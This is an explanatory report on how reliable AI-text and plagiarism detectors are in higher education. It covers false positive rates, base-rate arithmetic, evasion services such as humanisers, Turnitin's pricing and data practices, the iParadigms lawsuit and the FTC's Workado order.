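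The false positive rate also depends on the kind of text tested. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of texts in one of these tests and 4 per cent in another, where 16 of its 19 errors were on fiction. Its competitor Pangram had put Originality.ai's rate at 9.24 per cent in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). A university can't assume that a rate measured on novels or scientific abstracts applies to first-year history essays.

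None of the tests in the table used ordinary coursework. There is much less independent evidence for Turnitin. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports that Lucky Atamhenwan of Central Queensland University gave Turnitin 81 sample essays, and it flagged none of those that people had written alone. It often overestimated the AI share in essays with 15 to 40 per cent AI writing and underestimated it in those with 70 per cent or more. The result for human-written essays is reassuring, but they were only some of the 81, far too few to confirm a false-positive rate below 1 per cent.

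### New models and missed texts

Detection rates are less stable than false positive rates. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 versions of language models, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite the PNAS abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5 per cent of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8 per cent of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

Their own detectors caught nearly all of a model's rewrites when trained on other rewrites by the same model. When trained only on earlier models from the same company, they still caught more than 85 per cent of rewrites by most new versions, but only 26.6 per cent of those by GPT-5 and 3.8 per cent of those by Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose word choice differed most from their predecessors'. Conversely, detectors trained on the latest OpenAI models caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

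A company can add text from a new model to its detector's training data only after the model comes out, but students can use the model from the first day. Turnitin's guide lists the models its English detector covers, the newest of which date from March 2026. The detector may well catch text from later models, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Honest writing with AI help

All the false positive rates above are for text written without any AI help. Karr and colleagues also asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the edited abstracts from 2013–15 and GPTZero flagged 38 per cent. For abstracts from 2023–25, Pangram flagged 80 per cent and GPTZero 49 per cent.

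The prompt asked for more than a spelling check, because the prose had to sound more human and at least some changes were required. Turnitin says that in its tests on human-written documents, corrections by Grammarly and similar tools mostly did not lead to a flag, but that text from Grammarly's paraphrasing feature probably would. In practice, correction and paraphrasing are hard to separate. Zhao, a student at the University of California, Davis, asked ChatGPT to improve only the grammar of six pieces. It also changed wording and structure, and Turnitin's score rose sharply for three of them.

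Karr and colleagues also ran the recent abstracts through the detectors unaltered. Pangram flagged 14.9 per cent and GPTZero 8.9 per cent, with much higher rates in theology than in chemistry (26.6 against 2.1 per cent for Pangram). The researchers see this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, but it is more likely that many of the recent abstracts had some AI help, which many journals allow. Neither detector flagged any abstract from 2013 to 2015, including the 74 in theology. If theologians' style alone caused the flags, the detectors should have flagged some of these older abstracts too.

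A detector can correctly flag AI use where there was no misconduct, because its result doesn't show whether the model supplied the argument or only tidied the sentences.

### How much a flag is worth

The chance that a flagged essay really is AI-written depends on three numbers. The detection rate s is the share of AI-written essays that the tool flags, f is its false positive rate, and p is the base rate. Out of all the essays checked, the tool correctly flags a share of sp and wrongly flags a share of f(1 − p), so

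share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a tool that flags 85 per cent of AI-written essays (s) and 1 per cent of human-written ones (f). The first rate is in the range of Turnitin's own figures, and the second is the highest allowed by the company's claim. If 10 per cent of the essays are AI-written, the tool flags 850 of those 1,000 essays and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones. If only 2 per cent are AI-written, it flags 170 of those 200 essays and 98 of the 9,800 human-written ones.

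| Base rate (p) | False positive rate (f) | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 4,250 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 850 | 90 | 90% |
| 2% | 1% | 170 | 98 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 850 | 9 | 99% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 170 | 10 | 95% |

When AI use is rare, the false positive rate (f) matters much more than the detection rate (s). If 2 per cent of essays are AI-written, a tool that catches all of them but has an f of 1 per cent will be right in only 67 per cent of its flags. With an f of 0.1 per cent, 95 per cent of flags are right, even if the tool misses 15 per cent of the AI-written essays. Half of all flags are wrong when the share of essays that are AI-written (p) equals f / (s + f), which is about 1.2 per cent when s is 85 per cent and f is 1 per cent.

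The base rate in the formula is the share of AI-written essays among those checked. A lecturer who runs only suspicious essays through the tool starts from a higher base rate, though perhaps not much higher. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them probably AI-written. GPTZero agreed with the officers on 67.8 per cent of the essays they thought were AI-written. If lecturers do about as well, their suspicion roughly doubles the odds that an essay is AI-written. A base rate of 2 per cent becomes 4 per cent, and the share of correct flags rises from 63 to 78 per cent. This calculation assumes that the lecturer and the software make unrelated mistakes, but stiff, formulaic prose can mislead both.

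### Forty essays by the same student

A student may hand in 40 essays during a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays and its errors are independent, the chance that a student who wrote all 40 honestly is flagged at least once is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. At the 0.51 per cent that Turnitin measured in 2024, it is about 18 per cent, and at Pangram's 0.02 per cent it is under 1 per cent.

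The errors are not independent, because the same student writes all 40 essays. Turnitin's guide says false positives can occur in text that varies little in structure, text that repeats itself, and paraphrase that adds no new ideas. A student who writes like that will probably do so in every course.

When errors cluster, the total number of false flags stays the same but they fall on fewer students. If 1,000 honest students write 40 essays each, a tool with a 1 per cent error rate wrongly flags 400 of the 40,000 essays. Independent errors would spread these over about 330 students. In an extreme case of clustering, 20 students would each have half of their essays flagged and the other 980 would never be flagged. The average student's risk of ever being flagged would then be 2 per cent instead of 33 per cent, but those 20 would look like repeat offenders. A committee that treated a second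 flag as confirmation of the first would be counting the same feature of the student's writing twice.

### Vanderbilt and Washington State

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. The university's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023) criticises the company for giving less than 24 hours' notice of the launch and no insight into how the tool worked. It also applies Turnitin's claimed false-positive rate of "less than 1 per cent" to the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt submitted in 2022, and estimates that the detector could have wrongly flagged around 750 of them. This is a projection, since the detector didn't exist in 2022, and it uses the upper limit of Turnitin's claim. However, nearly all of those papers were human-written, so the false-positive rate applies to almost the full total.

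Washington State University cancelled its contract for the AI detector in February 2026 and kept the text-matching software. In the memo, Davis, a vice provost, writes that the university used the detector on 148,547 assessments in the autumn term of 2024, and that even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would likely have meant about 1,485 false flags. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes every assessment was honest, and some students had certainly used AI. At Turnitin's measured rate of 0.51 per cent, there would still have been about 760 false flags in one term, and the students couldn't see the reports against them.

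Between 2023 and 2025, 33 per cent of the hearing board's cases about inappropriate AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had submitted a detector's result with no other evidence. This shows how often instructors relied on the detector alone, although the university's policy already ruled that out. It doesn't measure how often the detector was wrong, because some of those students may have used AI and the board heard only cases that instructors chose to pursue.

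WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records complaints that the university cancelled Turnitin's AI detection in the middle of a semester, and that some courses can't easily replace written assignments with in-person exams. The memo's advice to redesign assessments doesn't solve these instructors' problem for the current term.

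### "Most students use AI, so most flags are right"

The arithmetic supports this reply up to a point. At a base rate of 50 per cent, 99 per cent of flags in the example above are correct. AI use is also very common in some places. Isley and colleagues found that in the 2025 admissions round, 56 per cent of applicants had at least one essay that GPTZero classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written, although the programme forbade AI use. Since the same tool flagged almost nothing from the years before ChatGPT, most of the increase since then must be real.

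That figure counts applicants, however, and each of them wrote five essays. In the two earlier rounds, applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 AI-written essays on average. If that average also held in 2025, about a quarter of all the essays were AI-written. That is still high, but admissions essays are short, personal and written at home, with a lot at stake. The rate may be much lower in a small seminar where the lecturer reads drafts. If so, a university that applies its university-wide rate of AI use to that seminar will overestimate how reliable a flag is there.

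The bigger difficulty is that permitted uses of AI become more common along with prohibited ones. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 10,000 essays, students had AI write 1,000, wrote 3,000 themselves and had AI polish the prose as the rules allow, and wrote 6,000 without AI. If a detector flags 85 per cent of the first group, half of the second (close to GPTZero's result on recent abstracts) and 1 per cent of the third, it produces 850, 1,500 and 60 flags. Nearly all of them correctly indicate AI use, but only 35 per cent point to misconduct. A university that bans all AI use would count the polished essays as violations too, but where the rules allow polishing, more AI use can make a flag weaker evidence of cheating.

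### "Several detectors agree"

If two detectors each wrongly flag 1 per cent of honest essays and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag the same honest essay only once in 10,000. If 2 per cent of 10,000 essays are AI-written and both detectors catch the same 75 per cent of those, 150 joint flags will be correct and about one will be wrong. If the second detector instead repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 49 joint flags will be wrong, and only 75 per cent of all joint flags will be correct.

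Real detectors share some, but not all, of their mistakes. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 of their own detectors, each with a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. Together they flagged 11.9 per cent of human abstracts at least once, compared with the roughly 21 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Each wrongly flagged abstract got about two flags on average. These detectors had the same design and the same human training texts, so errors from different companies' products may overlap less.

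Requiring detectors to agree reduces wrong flags but misses more AI writing. In Epoch AI's test, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai got wrong, so checking with either one would have cleared all of those authors. But the university would have done just as well by using one of the better detectors from the start.

Disagreement between detectors is also hard to interpret. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI-written and 500 it had classified as human. GPTZero classified 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI-written or mixed. The two verdicts alone don't show which tool was wrong about those 118 articles.

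A lecturer who doubts a clean result and tries other tools until one flags the essay is much more likely to get a false flag. With 23 detectors, this would have raised the share of wrongly flagged abstracts from 1 per cent to almost 12 per cent. With the seven detectors of 2023, it would have wrongly flagged nearly all the students' TOEFL essays.

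## Evasion and the response to it

Most of the tests described so far used text that nobody had tried to disguise, but students were disguising text long before ChatGPT. When software gets good at catching one kind of cheating, some students switch to another. The companies then add a feature to catch that, and those students switch again. Each round has also required more of the students who don't cheat.

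### Reworded copying and paid essays

Text-matching software is much better at finding pasted text than disguised text. In the large test by Foltýnek and colleagues, Turnitin's scores fell sharply for paraphrased text and almost to zero for translated text. Some students also used characters that look normal but stop the software from matching the words. Turnitin now warns lecturers about these characters. The warning has little effect on honest students unless an unusual font sets it off.

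Rewording is harder to police, because lecturers teach students to put sources into their own words. Whether it is plagiarism depends largely on whether the student credits the source, and a lower similarity score doesn't show that. According to an investigation reported by Times Higher Education, some staff at one English college encouraged students to paraphrase to lower their scores, and sent some of them to AI tools or essay mills, which sell essays written to order. The investigation found the college in breach of its conditions of registration with the regulator, the Office for Students.

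Plagiarism-detection software has nothing to match in a paid essay, because the writer produces a new text for each customer. Across 65 studies of 54,514 participants, dating back to 1978, an average of 3.52 per cent of students admitted that someone else had done an assignment for them. Turnitin gave a much higher figure, one in seven students, when it welcomed England's ban on essay mills, according to FE News' *Turnitin welcomes UK Government essay mill ban*. The average may well be too low for recent students, since it covers forty years and not everyone admits to cheating. But Turnitin's estimate also needs caution, because the company sells software to universities worried about essay mills. In the late 2010s, a group of 96 online sellers charged about US$32 per 1,000 words, less than traditional essay mills.

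Turnitin responded with a tool that compares an essay with the same student's earlier work and estimates whether one person wrote both. It needs a file of each student's past writing, and it can make students look suspicious if they improve quickly, change subject or get help from a writing tutor. Like an AI-text detector, it relies on writing style, so the student has no matching source to check and dispute.

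### The bans on selling essays

Several governments have targeted the sellers instead. Ireland passed a ban in 2019 and Australia in 2020, according to *Is this the end of essay cheating?* (2022), an article by the plagiarism-checking company ScanMyEssay. England followed with the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*, which makes it a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, to provide or advertise a commercial service that completes all or part of an assignment for a student when the result "could not reasonably be considered to have been completed personally by the student". Students who buy essays commit no offence under these provisions, but their universities can still punish them.

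Supporters of the English law did not expect many convictions and hoped instead that it would change students' attitudes, according to Times Higher Education's *Judge contract cheating law ‘on culture change, not prosecutions’* (2022). Before the law took effect, Tom Yates of the Quality Assurance Agency, which reviews standards in British higher education, said academics should not expect many convictions. ScanMyEssay pointed out that many essay mills operate from abroad and that countries with similar laws had seen few successful prosecutions.

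Other pressure on the sellers also had disappointing results. PayPal announced in April 2019 that it would stop working with essay mills. More than four years later, Plagiarism Today's *What is Next for Essay Mills?* (2023) found that the sites were still thriving and that many still took PayPal.

Australia has gone furthest in enforcement. Its higher education regulator, TEQSA, began by having internet providers block 40 sites that together received about 450,000 visits a month from Australia. The total has since reached 475, according to TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity*. That total reflects the regulator's effort more than its success, because a blocked seller can reopen at a new address. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, suggested in 2022 that the blocks might send customers to sites not on the list.

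The first penalty under the Australian law came in March 2026, against Chegg, an American homework-help company. TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws* reports that the Federal Court found Chegg broke the law three times through its "Expert Q&A" service and ordered it to pay A$500,000 plus A$150,000 in costs. Times Higher Education's *Chegg fined by Australian court for facilitating cheating* (2026) reports that the students involved were at Monash University. Chegg is a large company with a known address, which makes it much easier to sue than an anonymous website.

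Chegg had already lost most of its business before the judgment. Information Age reports that its subscribers fell from 8.1 million in 2022 to 2.87 million in 2025, and its yearly revenue in Australia from A$12 million to A$3 million. The penalty equals about two months of that reduced Australian revenue. The most likely cause of the decline is AI tools that did the same job for little or no money. It is unclear whether bans written for human ghostwriters could also apply to an AI company whose system writes an essay on request, but the English definition doesn't obviously exclude one.

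### AI text and the services that rewrite it

ChatGPT gave every student something close to a custom essay for free, but it also created new work for some existing essay sellers. Turnitin quotes Thomas Lancaster, a British expert on paid cheating, as saying that some students have moved from essay mills to AI. Lancaster has also heard of a market in which students draft with AI and then pay a writer to rework the text so that detectors don't flag it.

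Most of that reworking is now automatic. Programs called humanisers rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human. *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper on detecting their output, found that they can also remove watermarks. When it appeared in January 2025, two of the four most popular writing tools in OpenAI's store of custom chatbots were humanisers. Public leaderboards now compare between 11 and 14 of them every month. Popularity in a store doesn't show how many students hand in humanised text, and surveys help only a little. In one large American study, about 9 per cent of students admitted to outright cheating with AI, but much other use falls in a grey area, according to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

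The services vary widely in how well they evade detection. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, examined what 11 commercial humanisers did to 33 AI-written texts, including essays, news articles and business emails. Seven commercial detectors had given each rewritten text a probability of being human. The average ranged from 0.13 for the weakest service to 0.96 for the strongest, so some customers pay for a service that does little to avoid detection.

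Karr and colleagues tested one service on the research abstracts they had asked Gemini to polish or write. The table shows the share of abstracts that each detector flagged before and after the service rewrote them. The first column gives the figures for polishing alone.

| Detector and period of the abstracts | AI only polished the abstract | All AI versions, before rewriting | All AI versions, after rewriting |
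|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, 2013–15 | 64% | 81% | 1.5% |
| GPTZero, 2013–15 | 38% | 56% | 4.0% |
| Pangram, 2023–25 | 80% | 87% | 3.4% |
| GPTZero, 2023–25 | 49% | 62% | 3.9% |

An author who had AI improve their own abstract was therefore between 9 and 43 times as likely to be flagged as one who put AI text through the service. The test covered only one service and used abstracts rather than essays. The detectors may have improved since, but a gap that large would probably remain even if they had improved a lot.

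Crude attempts to evade detection can make AI text easier to detect. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small language model to rewrite ChatGPT's answers, and after a light rewrite all the detectors it tested could tell them from human answers at least as well as before. Heavier rewriting mostly moved the scores towards the uncertain middle rather than into the range typical of human writing.

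Rewriting also damages the text. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, dates, names and phrases in quotation marks survived in the 20 source texts that contained them. Depending on the service, 35 to 65 per cent of these texts had at least one such detail changed or dropped. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, many of which were only sample wordings or rhetorical questions. But even when only numbers and names were counted, 10 of the 11 services altered something in at least a fifth of the texts. A lecturer who looks up the quotations and figures in a suspicious essay may therefore find errors that the student has to explain. Honest students also misquote, but both sides can check a quotation, which they can't do with a detector's percentage.

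### What the sellers added

To counter evasion, Turnitin added a feature in July 2024 that looks for AI text reworded by a paraphrasing tool. According to Turnitin, its report splits the AI percentage into text that is likely AI-generated and text that is likely AI-generated and then paraphrased. In August 2025 it added detection of text that humanisers have modified. Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) presents this ability as the company's claim, and Karr and colleagues did not include Turnitin in their test.

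Universities did not have to switch the second feature on. The University of Bristol told staff in its *Turnitin AI detection update* (2025) that they did not need to change their settings and that the report would look the same, so lecturers could not tell from a report's appearance that the method had changed.

Detectors can catch more rewritten text, but this can mean more false flags. Wang and colleagues also compared five detectors on 92 passages by American federal agencies and on AI versions of them rewritten by a freely available humaniser. They set each detector to wrongly flag 5 per cent of the human passages. The best, a general-purpose AI model asked who had written the text, caught 57 per cent of the rewrites, and the other four caught between 5 and 20 per cent. At its ordinary cut-off, the same model called 24 per cent of the human passages AI-written. Turnitin aims for a false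 positive rate below 1 per cent, and any company that keeps to such a limit will have to let many rewritten essays through.

### Records of how a text was written

The newest products examine how a text was written. Many lecturers now check a document's version history. A thousand words appearing at once just before the deadline suggests that the student pasted them in. Grammarly sells an "authorship" tool that does this analysis for lecturers. In May 2025 Turnitin launched Clarity, a controlled environment in which students write their assignments.

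Goldbach (2026), who built plagiarism-detection tools for a decade, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a matched sentence with a publication date held up in a hearing, whereas a detector produces a number without an explanation. Goldbach wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work. Karr and colleagues likewise recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own account of the work.

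People can fake a version history too. The Star describes programs called autotypers, which enter AI text into a document slowly, with invented typos and corrections, so that a person appears to have typed it. One was registered to a medical professor at Emory University, who said a teenage son had made it and took it down after reporters called. Goldbach's second suggestion, having students defend their work, is harder to get around, because a student who faked the history may not be able to explain the argument. But it takes far more of a lecturer's time than opening a report.

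These records burden honest students more than any earlier tool did. A student who plans on paper, dictates, or writes in a program that keeps no history has little evidence of their work. Someone who drafts in one document and pastes the result into another leaves the same trace as someone who cheated. A student who writes in a monitored environment must let the university see their false starts, their working hours and every sentence they deleted.

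### Who escapes and who pays

Evasion also makes the remaining flags less reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them AI-written, the detector flagged 850 essays correctly and 90 wrongly. If half of the AI users put their essays through a service that leaves only 4 per cent of them flagged, the correct flags fall to 445 and the wrong ones stay at 90, so one flag in six is wrong instead of one in ten. If all of them do, the detector flags 40 AI-written essays and 90 human-written ones. The lecturer sees fewer flags and might conclude that cheating has declined.

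The students a detector still catches are those who didn't know about evasion services, couldn't pay for them, chose a bad one or saw no reason to hide what they had done. The last group includes students who believed their use of AI was allowed.

The Star reports that many honest students are willing to spend US$10 to US$20 a month on premium tools because detectors sometimes flag legitimate work. Some companies sell to both sides. Scribbr offers its *AI Humanizer* on the same website as its AI detector and plagiarism checker.

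Moorhouse and Jia (2026), in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, describe a black market in Hong Kong where students can pay a few dollars for a report from the same detector their university uses. Some edit and resubmit an essay until the score looks safe. Prices rise during assessment periods. Sellers promise that the software won't store the drafts, but customers complain that it did, and that they were accused of plagiarism when they submitted the final version. A student who wrote every word could face a misconduct case this way, because the finished essay matches their own draft.

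Moorhouse and Jia, who teach English at the City University of Hong Kong, worry most about what this does to learning. Their students now treat revision mainly as a way of lowering the score, and some make their prose worse on purpose. The evidence comes from the two teachers' conversations and observations, not a survey, and they say the size of the market is hard to know. But the behaviour fits the incentives, since a student who has heard that smooth, regular prose attracts flags has a reason to avoid writing that way, even if they have never used AI.

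### The case for a tool that people can beat

A detection tool can still be useful even if some people get around it. A lot of cheating is unplanned, and a student who pastes in a chatbot's first answer hasn't researched humanisers. The detectors that Epoch AI tested caught nearly all text of that kind. Detection also makes cheating harder and less certain to succeed, because the student has to find a service that works, pay for it and check what it did to the quotations. That may be enough to deter someone who could write the essay in an evening.

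The evidence gives this argument only modest support. The share of papers that Turnitin flags as mostly AI-written has more than quadrupled since it launched its detector. The rise might have been steeper without the detector, and many students had little reason to fear it because they never see the report or hear that anyone acted on it. But many students hand in AI text without disguising it, which would be surprising if the threat of detection were strong. The studies of warnings about text-matching software, described earlier, were just as inconclusive.

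Moorhouse and Jia point out that deterrence also has to be weighed against its drawbacks. Plagiarism software has the advantage here, because an honest student can answer a match by pointing to the reference but has no equally simple answer to an AI detector's flag. A university can keep most of the deterrent by using the flag as a reason to talk to the student about the essay. It shouldn't treat a low score as a sign of honesty, because the students with the lowest scores may include some who paid to have them lowered.

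## Who sells the tools and who checks their claims

Universities choose and pay for these tools, usually through a licence priced per student. Students upload their papers but can't switch to another supplier when the tool makes mistakes. If the university has switched on storage, the company keeps each paper and compares later ones with it, which makes the product more valuable to the company.

### Why the company wants the papers

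A search engine can find a paragraph copied from a website, but not an essay that a student got from a friend at another university. Turnitin can find the essay if both universities store their papers with it. In Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026), Thomas Lancaster, an expert on paid cheating, said the main problem with a university building its own tool is that it would lack other universities' papers. A new competitor with equally good software would have the same problem until it had collected enough papers.

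Turnitin has advertised the size of its database of student papers for decades. The database had reached 1.9 billion papers by June 2025, according to *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), an investigation by CalMatters and The Markup that Undark reprinted. Turnitin also used student writing to develop its AI-text detector. In 2019 the media group Advance Publications bought the company for $1.75 billion, more than all educational-technology start-ups had raised the year before.

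California's community colleges signed an agreement in 2016 with VeriCite, a smaller company that let lecturers search only papers from campuses under the same contract. Colleges could opt out of pooling their students' work, and VeriCite claimed no rights over it. Turnitin bought VeriCite in 2018 and changed the terms so that papers went into Turnitin's global database under a perpetual licence. When Turnitin bought another competitor, Unicheck, in 2020, El Camino College switched suppliers to avoid the same terms.

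### What colleges pay

College of the Canyons, a community college north of Los Angeles, has records of what it paid for plagiarism-detection software over 21 years. One professor's trial licence cost $120 in 2004. The next year the college paid 75 cents per student, less than $6,500 altogether, for unlimited use by all its teachers. In 2025 it paid almost $47,000 for text matching and AI detection, which brought its spending over the whole period to more than half a million dollars.

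Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, the professor who had first tried the software, largely stopped using it after a few years because a search engine was enough. Then the college paid to build Turnitin into its online course system, which scans every assignment by default, and she started looking at the reports again. The default setting brings the company more papers and puts its reports in front of lecturers who had lost interest.

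The reporters found that 57 Californian institutions had spent more than $15 million on Turnitin. The real total must be much higher, because the state has 149 public colleges and universities and most of those that replied sent only three to seven years of records. In Britain, a procurement notice on the government website Find a Tender (2025) records a two-year contract worth £149,419 including tax.

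Colleges can't easily tell whether they are getting a good price. In the 2021–22 school year, the City University of New York paid $1.79 per student, Berkeley $2.11, Cal State Long Beach $3.03 and a continuing-education division at UC Irvine $6.50 for the same product, according to The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025). Michel Davidoff, who used to negotiate technology purchases for the California State University system, told the reporters that small colleges with little name recognition get the worst deals.

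The same records show how the AI detector spread through Cal State. In 2025 the basic text-matching licence cost $2.71 per student, and Turnitin first offered a version with AI detection for $3.19. Six campuses bought it. The chancellor's office told Turnitin that other campuses wanted the detector but couldn't afford it, and Turnitin offered a further discount if the office bought it for the whole system. The office paid about $100,200, and 16 more campuses got the detector without each having to decide whether it was worth the money. Cal State spent more than $1.1 million on Turnitin that year, about a seventh of it on the detector.

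Universities rarely ask how well a detection tool works when it costs only a few dollars per student. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo did consider whether its tool was worth the money, and cancelled it in 2024 because too few teachers used it. The university had spent $171,000 on the tool over four years.

### The students who sued

In 2007, four high school students, two from McLean High School in Virginia and two from Desert Vista High School in Arizona, sued Turnitin's parent company, iParadigms, for archiving their papers. Both schools gave a zero to anyone who didn't submit through Turnitin, and both had chosen to have it archive the papers. Three of the students had added a note to their papers objecting to this, but Turnitin archived them anyway, as the schools had requested. The students, who had registered copyright in the papers, lost in the district court and again on appeal, in the Fourth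 Circuit's *A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (2009).

The district court gave two reasons. First, the students had clicked "I Agree", and the agreement protected the company from liability. The court rejected the argument that the company had forced them to agree, because any pressure had come from the schools. The students also couldn't escape the agreement because of their age, since they had kept its benefit, school credit. Second, the court found that the archiving was fair use, which in American law allows some copying without the owner's permission. The appeal judges relied only on fair use and left open whether the click had created a binding contract.

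American courts weigh four factors in a fair-use case, and the first, the purpose of the copying, largely decided this one. Turnitin stored the papers to compare them with others, not for what they expressed. The judges called this use transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, and gave that more weight than the money the company made from it.

The students replied that Turnitin often failed to catch plagiarism, because paraphrased copying could escape detection and the software sometimes missed even word-for-word copying. The judges held that it didn't have to work perfectly and that the possibility of a better system made no difference. That is reasonable in copyright law, but it means the best-known court victory for plagiarism software includes no finding about its accuracy.

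The judges agreed with the district court that the second factor, the nature of the work, favoured neither side. The students' papers were unpublished and included fiction and poetry, which copyright protects most strongly. This could have helped the students, but nobody at iParadigms read the papers, and the company sent them only to the students' own teachers. The judges also found that the third factor, the amount copied, favoured neither side, because Turnitin had copied essentially all of each paper but only to compare it with others.

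The last factor is the effect on the market for the work. The students' most plausible argument was that archiving made their essays harder to sell to other students. But all four had testified that they would never sell them that way, because it would be dishonest. The judges added that Turnitin reduced demand for such essays without offering a substitute for them, and copyright doesn't protect against that kind of harm.

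The students also feared that a college or magazine using Turnitin might one day accuse them of copying their own work. The judges dismissed this as speculation, because anyone familiar with the software would recognise the match. Their reasoning now looks too optimistic, since some Hong Kong students who bought black-market reports complain that they were accused because of their own stored drafts.

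iParadigms also brought a claim against one of the students, A.V., who had uploaded work using a password meant for students at the University of California, San Diego. The students' lawyer had found the password on the internet. iParadigms said its staff spent about a week investigating what they feared was a technical fault. The district court rejected the claim, but the appeal judges revived it and sent it back.

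The ruling let a company profit from storing minors' whole unpublished papers, without paying them and against their written objections. But the judges considered only archiving papers for comparison, and much of their reasoning depended on the papers' content being irrelevant to that use. Training an AI-text detector on the papers is fairly close to that use, because the purpose is still to check other students' work. Training an essay-writing program on them would be much harder to defend, because its output could replace the students' own writing.

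### Selling to both sides

iParadigms also sold checks to the people whose work it was checking. Students could buy one through a service called WriteCheck before handing in a paper, and authors could screen a manuscript before a journal did. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is It Plagiarism?* (2011), an article on a blog about academic publishing, pointed out that the company was taking money from both sides and asked whether this was proper.

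An honest student could use WriteCheck to find a forgotten quotation mark, and a student who had copied could use it to see which sentences still needed rewording. The company had no obvious way of telling them apart and earned the same from each. Many universities now show students their reports before the deadline for free, which carries the same risk of misuse. But lecturers who do this don't profit from students' nervousness, whereas the company could, because students had more reason to buy WriteCheck if their university had bought Turnitin.

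### Who measures the accuracy

Most of what universities know about Turnitin's AI detector comes from Turnitin. Its tests have some value because they were large and some of the published results weakened the company's early claims. But Turnitin chose the texts, set the cut-off and decided what to publish, as AI companies do when they test their own marks for AI content.

Outsiders can't easily repeat these tests. Turnitin sells to institutions, so a researcher normally needs access through a customer. Some independent tests have included its detector, but the four large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 described earlier did not. Researchers who tested text-matching software had a similar problem when fewer than a third of the companies they asked agreed to take part. Sellers can therefore influence which products researchers test, though this doesn't show that any company was hiding poor results.

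The University of Greenwich's *Our decision to opt-out of using Turnitin’s AI detection tool* explains that the university couldn't assess the detector's accuracy or the likelihood of false positives, and that it doesn't adopt technology that could affect students' results without testing it first. Greenwich made the decision together with many other British institutions. Other customers accepted Turnitin's figures, but these institutions decided that students shouldn't bear the risk before the tool had been tested.

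Turnitin also publishes figures on how common cheating is, which can help it sell its detection software. In its press release *"Responsible" Use of AI in Education is a Range*, the company calls "traditional" plagiarism persistent because 6 to 7 per cent of papers have a similarity score above 80 per cent. But resubmitted drafts can easily score that high. Two staff members at College of the Canyons told CalMatters reporters that they almost never see traditional plagiarism in the reports any more. They were describing only one college, but they had looked at the papers behind the scores.

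### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, checked one seller's claim. Workado advertised that its AI detector could tell human from AI-generated writing with more than 98 per cent accuracy across all types of text. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) alleges that the company had no reliable evidence for this. The complaint also alleges that the model could classify only academic writing well, because of how it was trained, while Workado's customers mostly checked marketing texts. The model was right about 53 per cent of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

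The FTC compared the 53 per cent figure for Workado's AI detector to a coin toss, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). That comparison fits only if the detector was also wrong about half of human texts. The FTC's analysis suggests that 53 per cent is the share of AI texts the detector caught. If so, it could still have been useful, provided it rarely flagged human writing. The FTC's settlement announcement instead gives 53 per cent as the accuracy on general-purpose content, which would include human texts. Neither description includes a false positive rate, which an accused writer would need to know.

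The advertised 98 per cent accuracy had the same weakness. If 2 per cent of texts are AI-written, a program that labels every text human is 98 per cent accurate without detecting any of the AI-written ones.

The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, an article by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC compliance reports. The proposed version also required the company to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The order covers detectors of AI images and video as well as text. It includes no fine, and most of it lasts for 20 years.

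The order binds only Workado and is not evidence that other detectors are bad. Detectors that do well on academic writing may be what a university needs. The rule behind the order is still a good one for buyers, who can ask any seller what test produced an accuracy figure and whether the test texts resembled their students' essays.

### The 2026 licence dispute

Turnitin was due to change the user agreement that students and lecturers accept on 14 July 2026, according to *Turnitin End User License Agreement (EULA) and AI changes* (Piatt, 2026), a notice to staff at the University of Sussex. The new terms would have let it use student work for "improving or developing AI tools". Sam Dickinson, an officer of York Students' Union, examines that phrase in *A supplier shouldn’t be able to rewrite who owns students’ essays* (Dickinson, 2026). British higher-education bodies intervened on 13 July,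 and Turnitin paused the change for 60 days. It then ruled out any change during the 2026–27 academic year.

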